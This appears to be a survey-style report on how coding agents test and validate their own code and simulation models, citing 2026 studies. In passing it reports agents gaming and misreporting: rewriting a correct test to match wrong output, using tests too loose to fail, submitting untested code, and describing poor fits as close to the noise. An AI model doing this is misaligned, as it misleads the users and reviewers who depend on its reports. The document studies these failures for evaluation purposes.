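| Generic consistency checks | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took general properties, such as a symmetric stiffness matrix, as confirmation that its program was correct |
| Error shared by code and test | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter the same way in both |
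| Test changed to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
| Code changed after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna submitted an untested revision that produced negative accumulated plastic strain |
| Test too loose to fail | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the displacement it was checking |

A generic consistency check might confirm that the falling object speeds up. That would catch a wrong sign but not a wrong value for gravity. A loose tolerance can make a test even weaker. If a beam should move by 0.1 millimetres and the test accepts errors of up to 1 millimetre, a program that always returns zero passes. GPT-5.6 Luna's program passed a test of this kind and then failed all six of the benchmark's checks.

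Shared errors were therefore much less common than tests that left things out. But the percentages describe only failed runs, and the tests in successful runs may have had the same weaknesses. The classification is also rough, because the three judges agreed fully on only 104 of the 249 runs and a fourth model settled the rest.

A model that writes code well doesn't necessarily test it well. Without running anything, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program in 87.1% of attempts, the best result of the 15 models. But only about half of its tests accepted the correct program and also rejected the faulty ones the researchers had prepared. GPT-6 Astra scored about 82% on both measures.

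### Checks that pass with or without the repair

A test can also be correct but unrelated to the bug. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, give the example of an agent that has to fix how a program writes dates in different languages. The agent's test checks that the output is text, so it would have passed even before the repair.

Xu and Wu recorded 3,730 checks that agents ran while repairing bugs in 110 tasks. They reran each check on the original faulty code, the agent's code and the developers' own repair. Of the 2,548 passing checks that they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the faulty code, so they were no evidence that the bug was gone. In 23.8% of the runs without extra feedback, the agent submitted a patch supported only by such checks. These checks are verification, because they compare the code with the reported bug, although the paper calls them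 "validation evidence".

Checks that pass on both versions are still useful for showing that a repair broke nothing else. Of the checks that did detect the bug, 26.9% failed on the developers' repair, so they depended on details of the agent's own patch. Anyone who used them to judge other patches might reject good ones.

Xu and Wu then told agents, after each passing check, whether it would also have passed on the faulty code. With this feedback, 13.6% of runs ended with only uninformative checks, compared with 21.4% when agents got a general reminder to consider what their checks covered. The feedback gave a reviewer better grounds for judging a patch, but it didn't detectably increase the share of bugs repaired, which was 66.8% with the feedback and 66.0% with the reminder.

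### Mistakes that later work builds on

A missed mistake can do more damage if the agent continues working on the same code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* with 280 chains of 20 requests, based on the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request began a new conversation, but the agent worked on the code left from the previous request. Hidden tests checked every step, and the agent never saw the results.

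Ten agents completed an average of 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of chains of requests. A chain counted as complete if the final code passed all the hidden tests.

All-or-nothing scoring explains much of this drop, as it could on Xuan's workplace benchmark. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of getting each step right, it would get all 20 steps right 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The agents completed 39% of chains without an error, and their total reached 51% because they sometimes repaired an earlier mistake. The two headline figures therefore don't show that one mistake causes others.

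Better evidence comes from giving an agent the same request on two versions of the code, one containing a mistake the agent had made and not detected, and one written correctly by the project's developers. Kimi K3 failed 25.0% of requests on the faulty code and 5.6% on the developers' code. The figures were 28.5% and 13.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and 21.8% and 13.1% for Claude Fable 5, though the difference for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance. Agents did almost as well on agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests as on the developers' code, so the undetected mistakes caused the extra failures.

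When an agent's own tests passed, that was almost no evidence that it had done what the request asked. Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests for that request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. These figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for submissions without a passing run.

One reason is that agents tested the new feature but not the older ones it could affect. In one chain, GPT-5.6 added three decorators, which are labels that programmers can attach to a function to turn it into a command. The next request was to make the decorators work together. The agent, now in a new conversation, saw that they were recent and concluded that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It tested the decorators only in combination, and they worked, but two no longer worked on their own. Across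 all the agents, 44% of the first errors in a chain broke something that had worked before.

Cuadron and Gupta also tried a minimal form of outside help. After each failed request, they told the agent once that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, with individual agents gaining between 1 and 22 percentage points. In separate runs, starting a new conversation without the message did not help, so the gain came from being told of the failure. For two models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the original message.

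The message was reliable because it came from the hidden tests. Most users don't have such tests, so they would need another way to find out which work is wrong.

### Whether agents can judge finished code

A second agent could review the work instead. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models judge pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong, that the same agent had written for the same request. The reviewers could write and run tests, but they were right only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

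Seven of the models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, caught more mistakes but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct programs. The task was harder than ordinary review because the wrong programs contained only mistakes that their authors had already missed, but a second reviewer is supposed to catch those mistakes.

The OpenAI models were also more lenient with their own programs. Each accepted 68–82% of its own wrong programs but only 37–52% of other models' wrong programs. They also rejected fewer of their own correct programs, so they were accepting more of their own code overall, not simply judging familiar code better. They seem to have favoured solutions that matched their own reading of the request, even when that reading was wrong.

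### Separating the tester from the builder

A tester who works from the specification is more likely to avoid the builder's assumptions than a reviewer who starts from the builder's code. Hamdi and colleagues tried this by giving coding and testing to separate agents. They measured how consistently each arrangement succeeded, because an engineer needs a program to be right every time.

They ran every task five times and calculated two scores. Pass@3 estimates the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass^3 the chance that all three do. If c of n attempts succeed, then

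Pass@3 = 1 − C(n − c, 3) / C(n, 3)

Pass^3 = C(c, 3) / C(n, 3)

where C(a, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from a. Suppose three of five attempts succeed. There are ten ways to choose three of the five attempts. Only two attempts failed, so every group of three includes a success and Pass@3 is 100%. Only one group consists entirely of successes, so Pass^3 is 10%. A high Pass@3 is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is correct.

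Claude Opus 5, working alone in a simple harness, reached 96.5% on Pass@3 but 77.1% on Pass^3. When the roles were separated, GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it. The tester had the specification and could run the program, but it couldn't read the source code or the coder's conversation. It kept its tests from one version to the next, described any faults to the coder, and alone decided when to submit. This pair reached 97.6% on Pass@3 and 88.8% on Pass^3.

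The comparison between 88.8% and 77.1% does not isolate the benefit of a separate tester, because the models differ. On their own, Fable 5.1 scored 79.4% on Pass^3 and Astra 68.8%, but neither could run its code in those attempts. The experiment never had either model code and test alone with the same tools, so part of the gain may come from running and revising code. With the roles reversed, the pair scored 84.7%.

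In one run, a separate tester, Astra, found errors that the coder's own check had missed. The coder, Fable 5.1, had compared its program for stretchy materials with an exact solution and found a difference of about 10⁻¹¹. Astra tried other loads and shapes and found errors, which led to a first correction. Astra then shifted the whole boundary of an object by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved by that amount too, but one did not. Fable 5.1 traced this to a wrong derivative, and the corrected program passed all 27 of Astra's checks and the benchmark's own checks. Across the 170 runs of both pairings, however, testers still approved 16 wrong programs.

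*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) isolated the effect of a fresh start more carefully. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services (documents and payments, room booking, and equipment loans) and wrote tests for them. The same model then acted as an independent verifier in a new conversation, where it first wrote tests from the specification alone and then added more after reading the code. The researchers compared the two sets of tests on versions of the services with 46 deliberate faults, and repeated the experiment five times.

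The builder's tests detected an average of 85.1% of the faults, and the verifier's tests detected 95.4%. The verifier did better on 11 faults, the builder on one, and they tied on the other 34. On the loans service, both found the same 14 of 15 faults every time.

In the payment service, a customer's app can attach a key to a payment so that resending the request doesn't charge the customer twice. The specification tied this key to the customer, not to one login session. The builder's code did this correctly in every run, but its tests never checked it, so they missed a deliberate fault that tied the key to the session. An agent that later changed the code could introduce the same fault without any of the builder's tests failing.

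All the builder's programs were correct, so the experiment could reveal only missing tests. It couldn't show whether a fresh conversation also prevents the builder and the tester from misreading a specification in the same way.

### The cost of false alarms

An independent tester can also misread the specification and reject correct code. In Sion and April's experiment, between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifiers' tests required behavior that was wrong or that the specification left open. Even at these low rates, wrong tests can often block correct programs if a release rule requires every test to pass. For example, a suite of 100 tests, each with an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, rejects a correct program about half the time. In the experiment, the same-model verifier's combined tests would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs.

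Cuadron and Gupta found a similar problem when four models wrote test suites from specifications alone. Between 44% and 70% of the suites failed to accept the developers' correct code.

The software that runs the tests can also cause false alarms. Sion and April's program ran some tests without their inputs, so those tests failed on every version of the code. This bug accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that first appeared to be wrong. The researchers noticed it after a builder refused to change its code and explained why the tests were failing.

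False alarms do less harm if the builder can dispute them. When Cuadron and Gupta wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten, the agents usually left working code intact, and the share of completed projects fell by at most 2 percentage points. The builder can't dispute a false alarm if an automatic rule blocks the release after any failure.

### Why independent programs fail together

An independent tester has to work out the right answers from the specification, much like a second programmer writing the same program. Engineers once hoped to make software very reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are unrelated, they should fail together on only one in a million.

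Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other, and ran every version on a million random inputs. Twenty-three versions were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make the same mistakes there even when they work alone.

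Programs written by coding agents also tend to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs that agents from several companies had written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

Most of the shared failures came from a geometry mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the circle through them can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them. This mistake appeared in every language and across several agents. The original specification was also ambiguous about how to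 compare angles, which led some programs to answer differently from the reference.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three. But more than half of the single-program average came from one unusually bad program, and two better ones could easily outvote it. Voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

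Cuadron and Gupta found that models also tend to fail at the same points in ordinary coding work. When two models both made an error in the same chain, their first errors came at the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions were unrelated.

Using a different company's model as the tester therefore doesn't guarantee that its mistakes will be independent of the builder's. In Sion and April's experiment, GPT-5.5 as the verifier detected 85.1% of the faults, no more than the builder's own tests and fewer than the same-model verifier. This result doesn't show that mixing models is useless, because GPT-5.5 may have been a weaker tester. Hamdi and colleagues' successful pairs combined two companies' models, but the study never tried one model in both roles, so it can't show that the mixture helped.

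### When the specification is wrong

An independent tester improves verification, but does not provide validation when working from the same wrong specification as the builder. If the specification for a falling parcel leaves out air resistance, a tester who never sees the builder's work will calculate the same speed as the builder, 44.3 m/s after a fall of 100 metres, and so will any additional testers. To find the error, someone has to question the specification or measure a real fall.

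A careful tester can at least notice where a specification is unclear. When Sion and April's verifiers worked from the specification alone, they raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. In several runs, they asked how the document service should treat upper and lower case in letters outside the basic English alphabet, which the researchers had deliberately left open. The people who will use the service have to answer such questions, so the researchers propose that, before the builder starts, a person approve a "Verification Contract" stating what the tests must demonstrate.

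The verifiers never raised some questions, such as whether an administrator of the document service should be able to read other users' documents. The service let users read only the documents they owned. If the company needs administrators to have wider access, a service without it could pass every test by the builder and the verifier and still be wrong for the company.

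## Agents that build simulation models and what acceptance tests certify

A simulation that a coding agent writes is a model of a physical system, so verification and validation both apply in their original scientific sense. Researchers have accepted agents' models on very different evidence, from a simulation finishing its run to its results agreeing with laboratory measurements.

### What a completed run establishes

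A finished run is the weakest evidence that a simulation model is correct. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) tested agents on OpenFOAM, a free program for simulating fluid flow. The agents readily fixed errors that produced a message, such as a missing file, but people still had to look for errors that didn't stop a run.

A completed run is better evidence with some simulators than with others. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) presents JutulGPT, an agent that sets up simulations of flow through underground rock. Its simulator finishes only if it has conserved mass and solved its equations to within set tolerances, so the paper calls a completed run a certificate of physical validity. In the terms used here, this is only part of verification. It shows that the solver satisfied the given equations on the chosen grid, but not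 that the grid was fine enough or that the equations were right.

In one experiment, JutulGPT described a finished reservoir model in three texts, ranging from detailed instructions to a short journal-style summary, and three new agents each rebuilt the model from a different text. All three rebuilt models ran and looked plausible, but all differed from the original. One text, a technical report, did not mention how density changes with pressure, so the agent that used it made the fluids incompressible. The original had used the simulator's default, which allowed compression. As a result, water sank below the oil much faster in the rebuilt model. JutulGPT logs its assumptions, but it did not log the compressibility assumption because it had accepted the default without considering it.

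A simulation can also obey the laws of physics without being the one the user asked for. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, asked an agent for a simulation that injects 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second into underground rock for four years and then monitors it for six. The agent's input files set the rate to 5 or 10 kg per second and never stopped the injection. A mass-balance check passed because the stored carbon dioxide increased by the amount the simulation injected. The researchers added checks that compare the rate and stopping time with the request. These checks are also verification, because the request is the specification. Experts still have to judge whether the requested scenario suits the practical problem.

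Asking a language model to judge a simulation run may not help. In *CFD Forge*, Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani (2026) altered the records of a sound airflow simulation, for example by marking the solver as unfinished. A small Gemini model that was given the altered records without the results of the numerical checks accepted 12 of the 13 faults visible in them, every time it was asked. It accepted none when it was also given the check results, though the prompts differed in other ways too. A stronger model might do better without the check results. A simple rule that used no language model reached the same verdicts as the full system, so the numerical checks were enough to decide acceptance.

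Those checks have to measure the right quantity. In another of Oza and colleagues' simulations, the average drag on a cube had settled while the swings in the sideways force were still growing. In *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a wrong value passed a check that measured a flow's pattern but not its magnitude, and the error went unnoticed for thirteen prompts.

### Accepting a model against measurements

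*LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (Frochte and Schmidt, 2026) treats an agent like an engineering firm that supplies a model to a client. The agent receives a description of a device, recorded data and the noise level of each sensor, and must deliver a model in Modelica, a language in which engineers assemble models from library components such as springs, resistors and coils. It has one attempt, in which it chooses the components, writes its own program to fit their parameters, compares the result with the data and decides when to stop, all without feedback.

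Four of the five devices exist only in simulation: a mass with a spring and damper, a sled with friction, an electric motor with a flywheel, and a battery-powered drive train. Their "measurements" come from hidden reference models with random noise added. The fifth is a real switching magnet with laboratory data. A good match on the first four shows that an agent can reproduce another model's behaviour, and only the magnet data test agreement with a physical object.

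The researchers tested sixteen configurations, each a language model in a particular harness. Seven were dropped because they never got close to the noise level in their first three tasks. The other nine produced 138 graded runs on the simulated devices. Two of the nine, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and gpt-5.6-sol in Codex, solved all four tasks every time.

Frochte and Schmidt grade a delivered model in layers and record each result separately. A run solves a task if it passes the conformance and behaviour checks.

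| Layer | Question | How they grade it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Does the model compile and build its physics from permitted components? | Compiler and a reading of the file |
| Parameters | Are fitted values, such as a mass or resistance, close to independent values? | A tolerance for each value |
| Behaviour | Does the model reproduce the data? | Residual ratio for the simulated devices, nine features for the magnet |
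| Physical invariant | Does the model conserve energy where it turns electrical power into mechanical power? | Power balance |
| Expert reading | Could an engineer adapt the model to a changed device? | The magnet's builder read seven models |

The residual ratio compares the model's error with the sensor noise:

r = RMSE / σ

RMSE is the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical difference between the model and the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Even a perfect model differs from noisy data by about σ, so its ratio is close to 1. If the model also has a systematic error of typical size b, unrelated to the noise, then on average

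RMSE² = σ² + b², so r = √(1 + b²/σ²)

When b equals σ, r is √2, or about 1.41. Frochte and Schmidt use this value as their threshold, so a model passes if its systematic error is no larger than the noise for every measured quantity in every experiment the agent received.

The exact threshold hardly affected their results. Raising it from 1.3 to 1.6 increased the number of passing runs only from 84 to 87. But the threshold ties the required accuracy to the sensor's noise instead of the model's purpose. With sensor noise of 0.5 amperes, a model can pass with a systematic error of up to 0.5 amperes. If the sensor were twice as noisy, a model could pass with an error of up to 1 ampere. A client who needs a more accurate model therefore has to ask for it.

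### The motor that created energy

In the drive-train task, a battery powers a motor that turns a load through a gear, and the data record the battery current and the output speed. Qwen3.8, the smallest open-weight model in the study, built a simulation model with a residual ratio of 1.03 in every experiment, including one it had not used for fitting. The simulation model also passed five other experiments that no agent had seen. But in the first, 20-second experiment, the simulated motor took in 32.9 kJ of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kJ of mechanical energy.

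In a motor of this kind, the same constant k links voltage to speed (v = kω) and torque to current (τ = ki). The electrical power going in, vi, and the mechanical power coming out, τω, therefore both equal kωi. Modelica's library component has a single constant, but the agent rebuilt it from separate parts and fitted the constant separately for each equation. It got 0.614 for the voltage and 1.158 for the torque, so the simulated motor delivers about 1.89 times the energy it takes in.

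The data could not reveal the mistake because other wrong values compensated for it. The current follows the equation

L di/dt = U − Ri − k_e ω

where U is the battery voltage, R the resistance, L the inductance and k_e the voltage constant. Multiplying all four by the same factor leaves the current unchanged. The torque is the current times the separate torque constant k_t, so the torque and the speed don't change either.

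Suppose a motor turns steadily at 90 radians per second, with U = 100 volts, R = 1 ohm and k_e = 1. The current is (100 − 90)/1 = 10 amperes. Halving U, R and k_e leaves the current unchanged, at (50 − 45)/0.5 = 10 amperes. With k_t = 1 in both versions, each delivers 900 watts of mechanical power, but the first draws 1,000 watts from its battery and the second draws only 500.

More recordings of current and speed can't expose the error, because the two versions give the same values for both in every experiment. The delivered model's battery voltage, resistance and inductance were all too low by a factor of about 1.87, so a voltmeter reading or a data sheet would have exposed it. A power balance also exposes it, and needs no new data. The error would matter to an engineer who used the model to work out how much energy the battery must supply, because the answer would be too low by nearly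 half.

This was the only such case among 68 models that convert electrical power to mechanical power. In 64 of them, agents used the library component, which guarantees the power balance. Frochte and Schmidt added the balance to their acceptance checks after a model like this one had passed the earlier checks. They then searched all 162 models that met the component rules and found no other noticeable violation, but the study can't show how often such errors occur on other devices.

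The drive train also has an ambiguity that more data could resolve. Some successful models slow the motor with friction that grows with speed, as in the hidden reference model, while others use constant friction. Both fit because the speed stays within 15% of its average after the motor starts. In simulations, a load heavy enough to nearly stop the drive would distinguish the two. A client can identify the kind of friction from a wider range of experiments, but finding the energy error requires a different measurement or a law of physics.

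### Poor fits that agents delivered anyway

On the simulated devices, 48 runs met the component rules but failed on behaviour. In two of them, the file contained the agent's starting values instead of its fitted ones. One of these came with a report listing almost perfect values, although the file's error was 750 times the noise. Of the other 46 runs, 40 already exceeded the threshold on the data the agent had used for fitting, so most failures were not caused by new conditions. The median error of those 40 runs was 3.6 times the noise.

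The task stated the noise level but not the threshold. Knowing the noise level, an agent could have divided its error by it. In 23 of the 40 runs, the agent reported an excessive error or a limitation of the model. In another 11, it described the fit as close to the noise, which was inconsistent with its own numbers. One of these agents reported an error of 0.858 amperes with noise of 0.5 amperes, a ratio of 1.72. This implies a systematic error of about 0.7 amperes, which is larger than the noise.

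Many of the poor fits came from the same mistake in the agents' fitting programs. The data gave the force applied to the device only at regular intervals, and many agents joined these points with straight lines, which turned each sudden step into a ramp. Calibration then partly hid the mistake by adjusting the parameters to compensate. As a result, eight runs by three language models estimated the mass about 1.05% too low. On the first two tasks, 17 of the 22 poor fits used straight lines, compared with none of the 38 successful runs.

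Frochte and Schmidt then repeated three combinations of agent and task that had often failed. In some runs they gave the agent the original text, and in others they told it that the ratio must not exceed √2. In a third group they also told it to compare every error with the threshold, repair the model if necessary and report any remaining shortfall.

| Runs that solved the task | Original text | Threshold stated | Threshold and instructions |
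|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, spring and damper | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, sled | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8, sled | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Agents succeeded in 13 of the 24 runs with a stated threshold and in none of the nine without one. They compared their errors with the threshold in 23 of the 24 runs, and never described an excessive error in those 24 runs as close to the noise. In every successful run, the agent had also found a better way to reconstruct the force between the recorded points. The threshold made agents notice a poor fit, but they still had to find its cause. The researchers chose these cases because the agents had failed them, so the improvement may be smaller on other cases.

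The stated threshold also applied to the validation experiment. The agents could see that experiment and revise their models to match it, so only the five unseen experiments are an independent test.

A harness can also make an agent check its results before submitting them. *Beyond Executable Models* (2026) describes Pufibara, a harness for Modelica that is meant to submit a model only when simulation results support every engineering requirement. On the paper's own benchmark, Pufibara passed 202 tasks with each of two language models, while Claude Code passed 185 and 187 with the same models. The comparison doesn't show which part of the harness caused the improvement.

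### Comparing models with real objects

The residual ratio works poorly for the real magnet. Its armature snaps shut within a few milliseconds, so a model that predicts the right movement a fraction of a millisecond late can have a large error. Frochte and Schmidt instead graded nine features, such as closing times, release times and the steady current, with tolerances between 5% and 30%. Fourteen of the 35 runs with the original description got all nine within tolerance, but only one would have passed a residual test.

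These features describe what a switching magnet has to do, and their values come from a physical object, so this part of the study is validation. It covers one magnet in three experiments, and the feature list was lenient. The engineer who built the magnet rated the models' behaviour without knowing which agent had made each one or how it had scored. He judged seven of them "not good" overall, and five of those had passed all nine features.

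The builder also read seven of the models to see whether he could reuse them. Two of them, one by Claude Opus 5 and one by Kimi K3, predicted the magnet equally well, and no test of behaviour in the study distinguished them. The Opus model used parts with recognisable dimensions, including an inner pole with a radius of 5.35 mm, where the real one measures 4.9 mm. The Kimi model used fitted lengths and areas that matched nothing in the device. To design a magnet of a different shape, the builder would adapt the Opus model, but he would have to fit the Kimi model again. This comparison is one expert's judgement of a few models.

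Measuring the real object can also expose an error that a model shares with its checks. Wilke (2026), in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, gave a team of agents a single photograph of a steel shelf bracket. The agents estimated its dimensions, ran seven stress analyses and reported that the bracket would fail under their assumed load of 200 newtons. They had estimated its arms at 125 mm long and 2.5 mm thick, but the real arms measured 150 mm and 3 mm. Five of the ten dimensions were outside the agents' own 15% margin. One agent had checked the computed stress against a hand calculation, which agreed because it used the same wrong dimensions.

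Even someone who hung a weight on the bracket and measured how far it bent might have missed these errors. In the hand calculation, the amount the arm bends is proportional to its length cubed divided by its thickness cubed. Both dimensions were too small by the same proportion, so the errors cancel and the formula gives 7.5 mm either way. The errors do not cancel for stress, which the agents calculated as 480 megapascals. With the real dimensions, the same formula gives 400. Both values are well above the 200 megapascals at which the agents assumed the steel would start to yield, so the conclusion that the bracket fails under that load still holds.

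### Factory models that ran but gave wrong answers

In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) had agents model factories. A discrete-event simulation moves from one event to the next, such as a machine finishing a part or a worker going on a break. The researchers built SimuLean, a simulator for agents to use, and wrote 18 tasks ranging from a single machine to real production lines with published data.

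An agent's simulation model counted as valid if it matched a reference model for the same task within 5% for output and for how busy machines and workers were, and within 15% for queue contents and waiting times. Claude Opus 5.5 produced valid models in 93 of 108 attempts, typically in about two minutes.

Two of the 15 failed attempts ran out of tokens and left no model. The other 13 left models that ran without any error message and gave wrong answers:

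- In six attempts, the task said that demand "has doubled", but the starting model already included the increase. The agent doubled it again.
- In five, the model counted an operator as busy during a break.
- In two, the agent added a priority rule that the task didn't contain.

The six attempts with doubled demand are as much the fault of the instructions as of the agents. The instructions left a gap in the requirements that the agents could have closed by asking the client, but they never asked any questions.

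The full experiment had 243 attempts, including some by a second model and some with fewer tools, and produced 30 silent errors of this kind. SimuLean's automatic check, which builds each model and runs it briefly, caught none of them. The researchers wrote eight checks on general behaviour, such as whether any parts disappear. These flagged 16 of the 30 wrong models but also 21 of the 207 valid ones. One check, which looks for workers who are busy while their station is stopped, caught all 15 cases of the operator error. The researchers already knew the errors when they wrote the checks, so the checks may catch fewer in new models. The checks also can't detect that demand is twice what the client meant, because a model with the wrong demand can still be internally consistent.

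### How agents exposed an error in an expert's model

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira also asked agents to rebuild a published model of a welding workshop that makes parts for the foundations of offshore wind turbines. The original model, built by experts, predicted that each foundation would take 4.84 working days. Three versions that an agent wrote in Python from a text description predicted 5.11 to 5.14 days.

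The three versions agreed with each other but not with the original, so the researchers examined the original stage by stage and found that it reserved the wrong crane while workers fitted certain parts together. The corrected model gave 4.98 days per foundation. The change was small but important because the workshop has to finish one foundation per five-day week, and at that speed the models met the target in only about half of the simulated runs.

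The agent's first versions were also wrong. The researchers had written the description from the original model, so it included the faulty crane rule. The corrected result lies about halfway between the original result and those of the agent's versions. The difference between the original and the agent's results still showed that something was wrong. A match would have been misleading, because the agent had simplified some of the rules in the SimuLean models that came closest to the original figure.

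After the researchers corrected the description, all nine new models the agent built came within 0.4% of the corrected original. Each Python version cost about two dollars, so building a second model is a cheap way to look for errors.

But Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira acknowledge that such close agreement is still verification. The new models and the corrected original use the same process data and operating rules. One of the researchers also helped build the original and wrote the description. If real welders take longer than the times in the data, all ten models will be wrong by a similar amount. Validation would require measured times and output from a working factory.

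## Rewarding behaviour under real operating conditions

Records of what happens when people use ordinary software are the counterpart of measurements from a working factory. Developers can turn these records into rewards for coding agents, but the records that reflect real use most faithfully tend to arrive late and cost the most.

| Source | What developers observe | When | Main cost | How it can mislead |
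|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | An AI system operating the program or talking to the agent | Within minutes | Computing time | It doesn't behave like a person |
| Replay | How the agent or its code handles recorded requests | Minutes to hours | Collecting and refreshing the records | A recording can't react to new behaviour |
| Injected failures | How the code copes with a deliberate crash or delay | Minutes to hours | Building a safe copy of the system | Developers inject only failures they have thought of |
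| Staged release | Errors and speed on real traffic | Hours to weeks | Risk to the first users | Small groups miss rare failures |
| User feedback | What people accept, change or complain about | Seconds to hours | Running a product with many users | People judge only what they notice |
| Later outcomes | Reverted changes, outages and repairs | Weeks to years | Waiting and tracing causes | Other events produce the same outcomes |

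### Simulated users

The method that needs the fewest resources is to have another AI system play the user. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team does this for web pages. An AI planner reads the task and a description of the page, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. Browser-control software carries out the actions and records the screen. A judge model then scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against a checklist based on the task. Planning every action in advance takes less compute than choosing each one after seeing the last result, but the judge can't investigate something unexpected, as a person would.

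Using this judge as the reward in reinforcement learning led to higher test scores than using either of two judges that never operated the page. The team also used it to choose the best of four attempts at each task and trained a model on those attempts. The model's score in human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545. The team compared the trained model only with the same model before this training, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the judge's choices.

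The team measured the judge's consistency by repeating parts of the process five times for two models. When the judge rescored the same recordings, its ratings had standard deviations of 8.5 and 11.4 points, so the gain of 36 points is probably not just noise. But the same pages scored about 15 points higher when the planner also had the checklist, so the rating depends partly on which actions the planner tries.

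Getting individual verdicts right is harder than ranking models. A simpler Qwen judge, given only code and screenshots, ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91, but its verdicts matched theirs in only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Such a judge may be good enough for a leaderboard, but training depends more on individual verdicts because it rewards each attempt separately.

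Other simulated users talk to the agent instead of operating its product. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 AI simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course where people would object. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with the simulators than with people. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators.

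Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that testing with simulated customers overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

In coding, a simulated user may do part of the agent's job. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a real user who complained that a display was "just like not updating". The simulated user in the same session told the agent which incorrect function calls to fix. Its messages contained code 3.46 times as often as real users' messages. An agent trained with such a simulated user could learn to depend on diagnoses that most users can't give.

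Researchers are now basing simulators on real sessions. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of such sessions, users objected to or redirected the agent's work in nearly half of all turns. *UserSWE* (2026) uses 20,859 development sessions to model how a user's style changes during a conversation. In one example, its simulated user starts with a vague complaint, then guesses the wrong cause, and gives useful guidance only in the third message. This makes the conversation more realistic, but the task's author still has to specify what the user wants.

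### Replayed work and injected failures

Replaying real users' requests avoids having to invent them. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns recorded coding sessions into repeatable tasks, in which a program decides when to send each of the original user's messages. People could not reliably tell the resulting conversations from real ones. But the user wrote those messages in response to a different agent's work, so they may not fit what the new agent does. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) instead generates new replies based on the recorded user's goals and criteria. These replies fit the conversation better, but generating them reintroduces the risk that the simulator misjudges the user.

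*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Harvest, a benchmark that Meta builds from its developers' requests to a coding assistant. The system finds a request that led to a merged change, removes that change from the current code, and gives the developer's original words to a new agent. It then runs tests that fail without the change. Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the 132 tasks.

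Harvest includes only requests that led to a merged change after a single message, so it leaves out requests that the assistant couldn't handle or that needed discussion. At least half of the tasks have only one test that the change has to fix, and Jha and colleagues call passing the tests necessary but not sufficient. Harvest's requests are realistic, but it still verifies the code with tests and doesn't show how the code behaves in use.

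Such a benchmark also needs regular upkeep. Some of Meta's internal tools expire after 30 to 365 days, so the company can't recreate the conditions of an old task and has to replace tasks continually. But the new tasks are less likely to be in a model's training data.

Developers can learn how finished code behaves by replaying recorded traffic, which consists of requests that a live service received earlier. Liu and colleagues' agents would have learned from such traffic that many stored values are empty or only a few bytes long. However, recorded traffic probably won't include a crash at the worst moment, so engineers also cause failures deliberately, for example by stopping a program halfway through writing a file.

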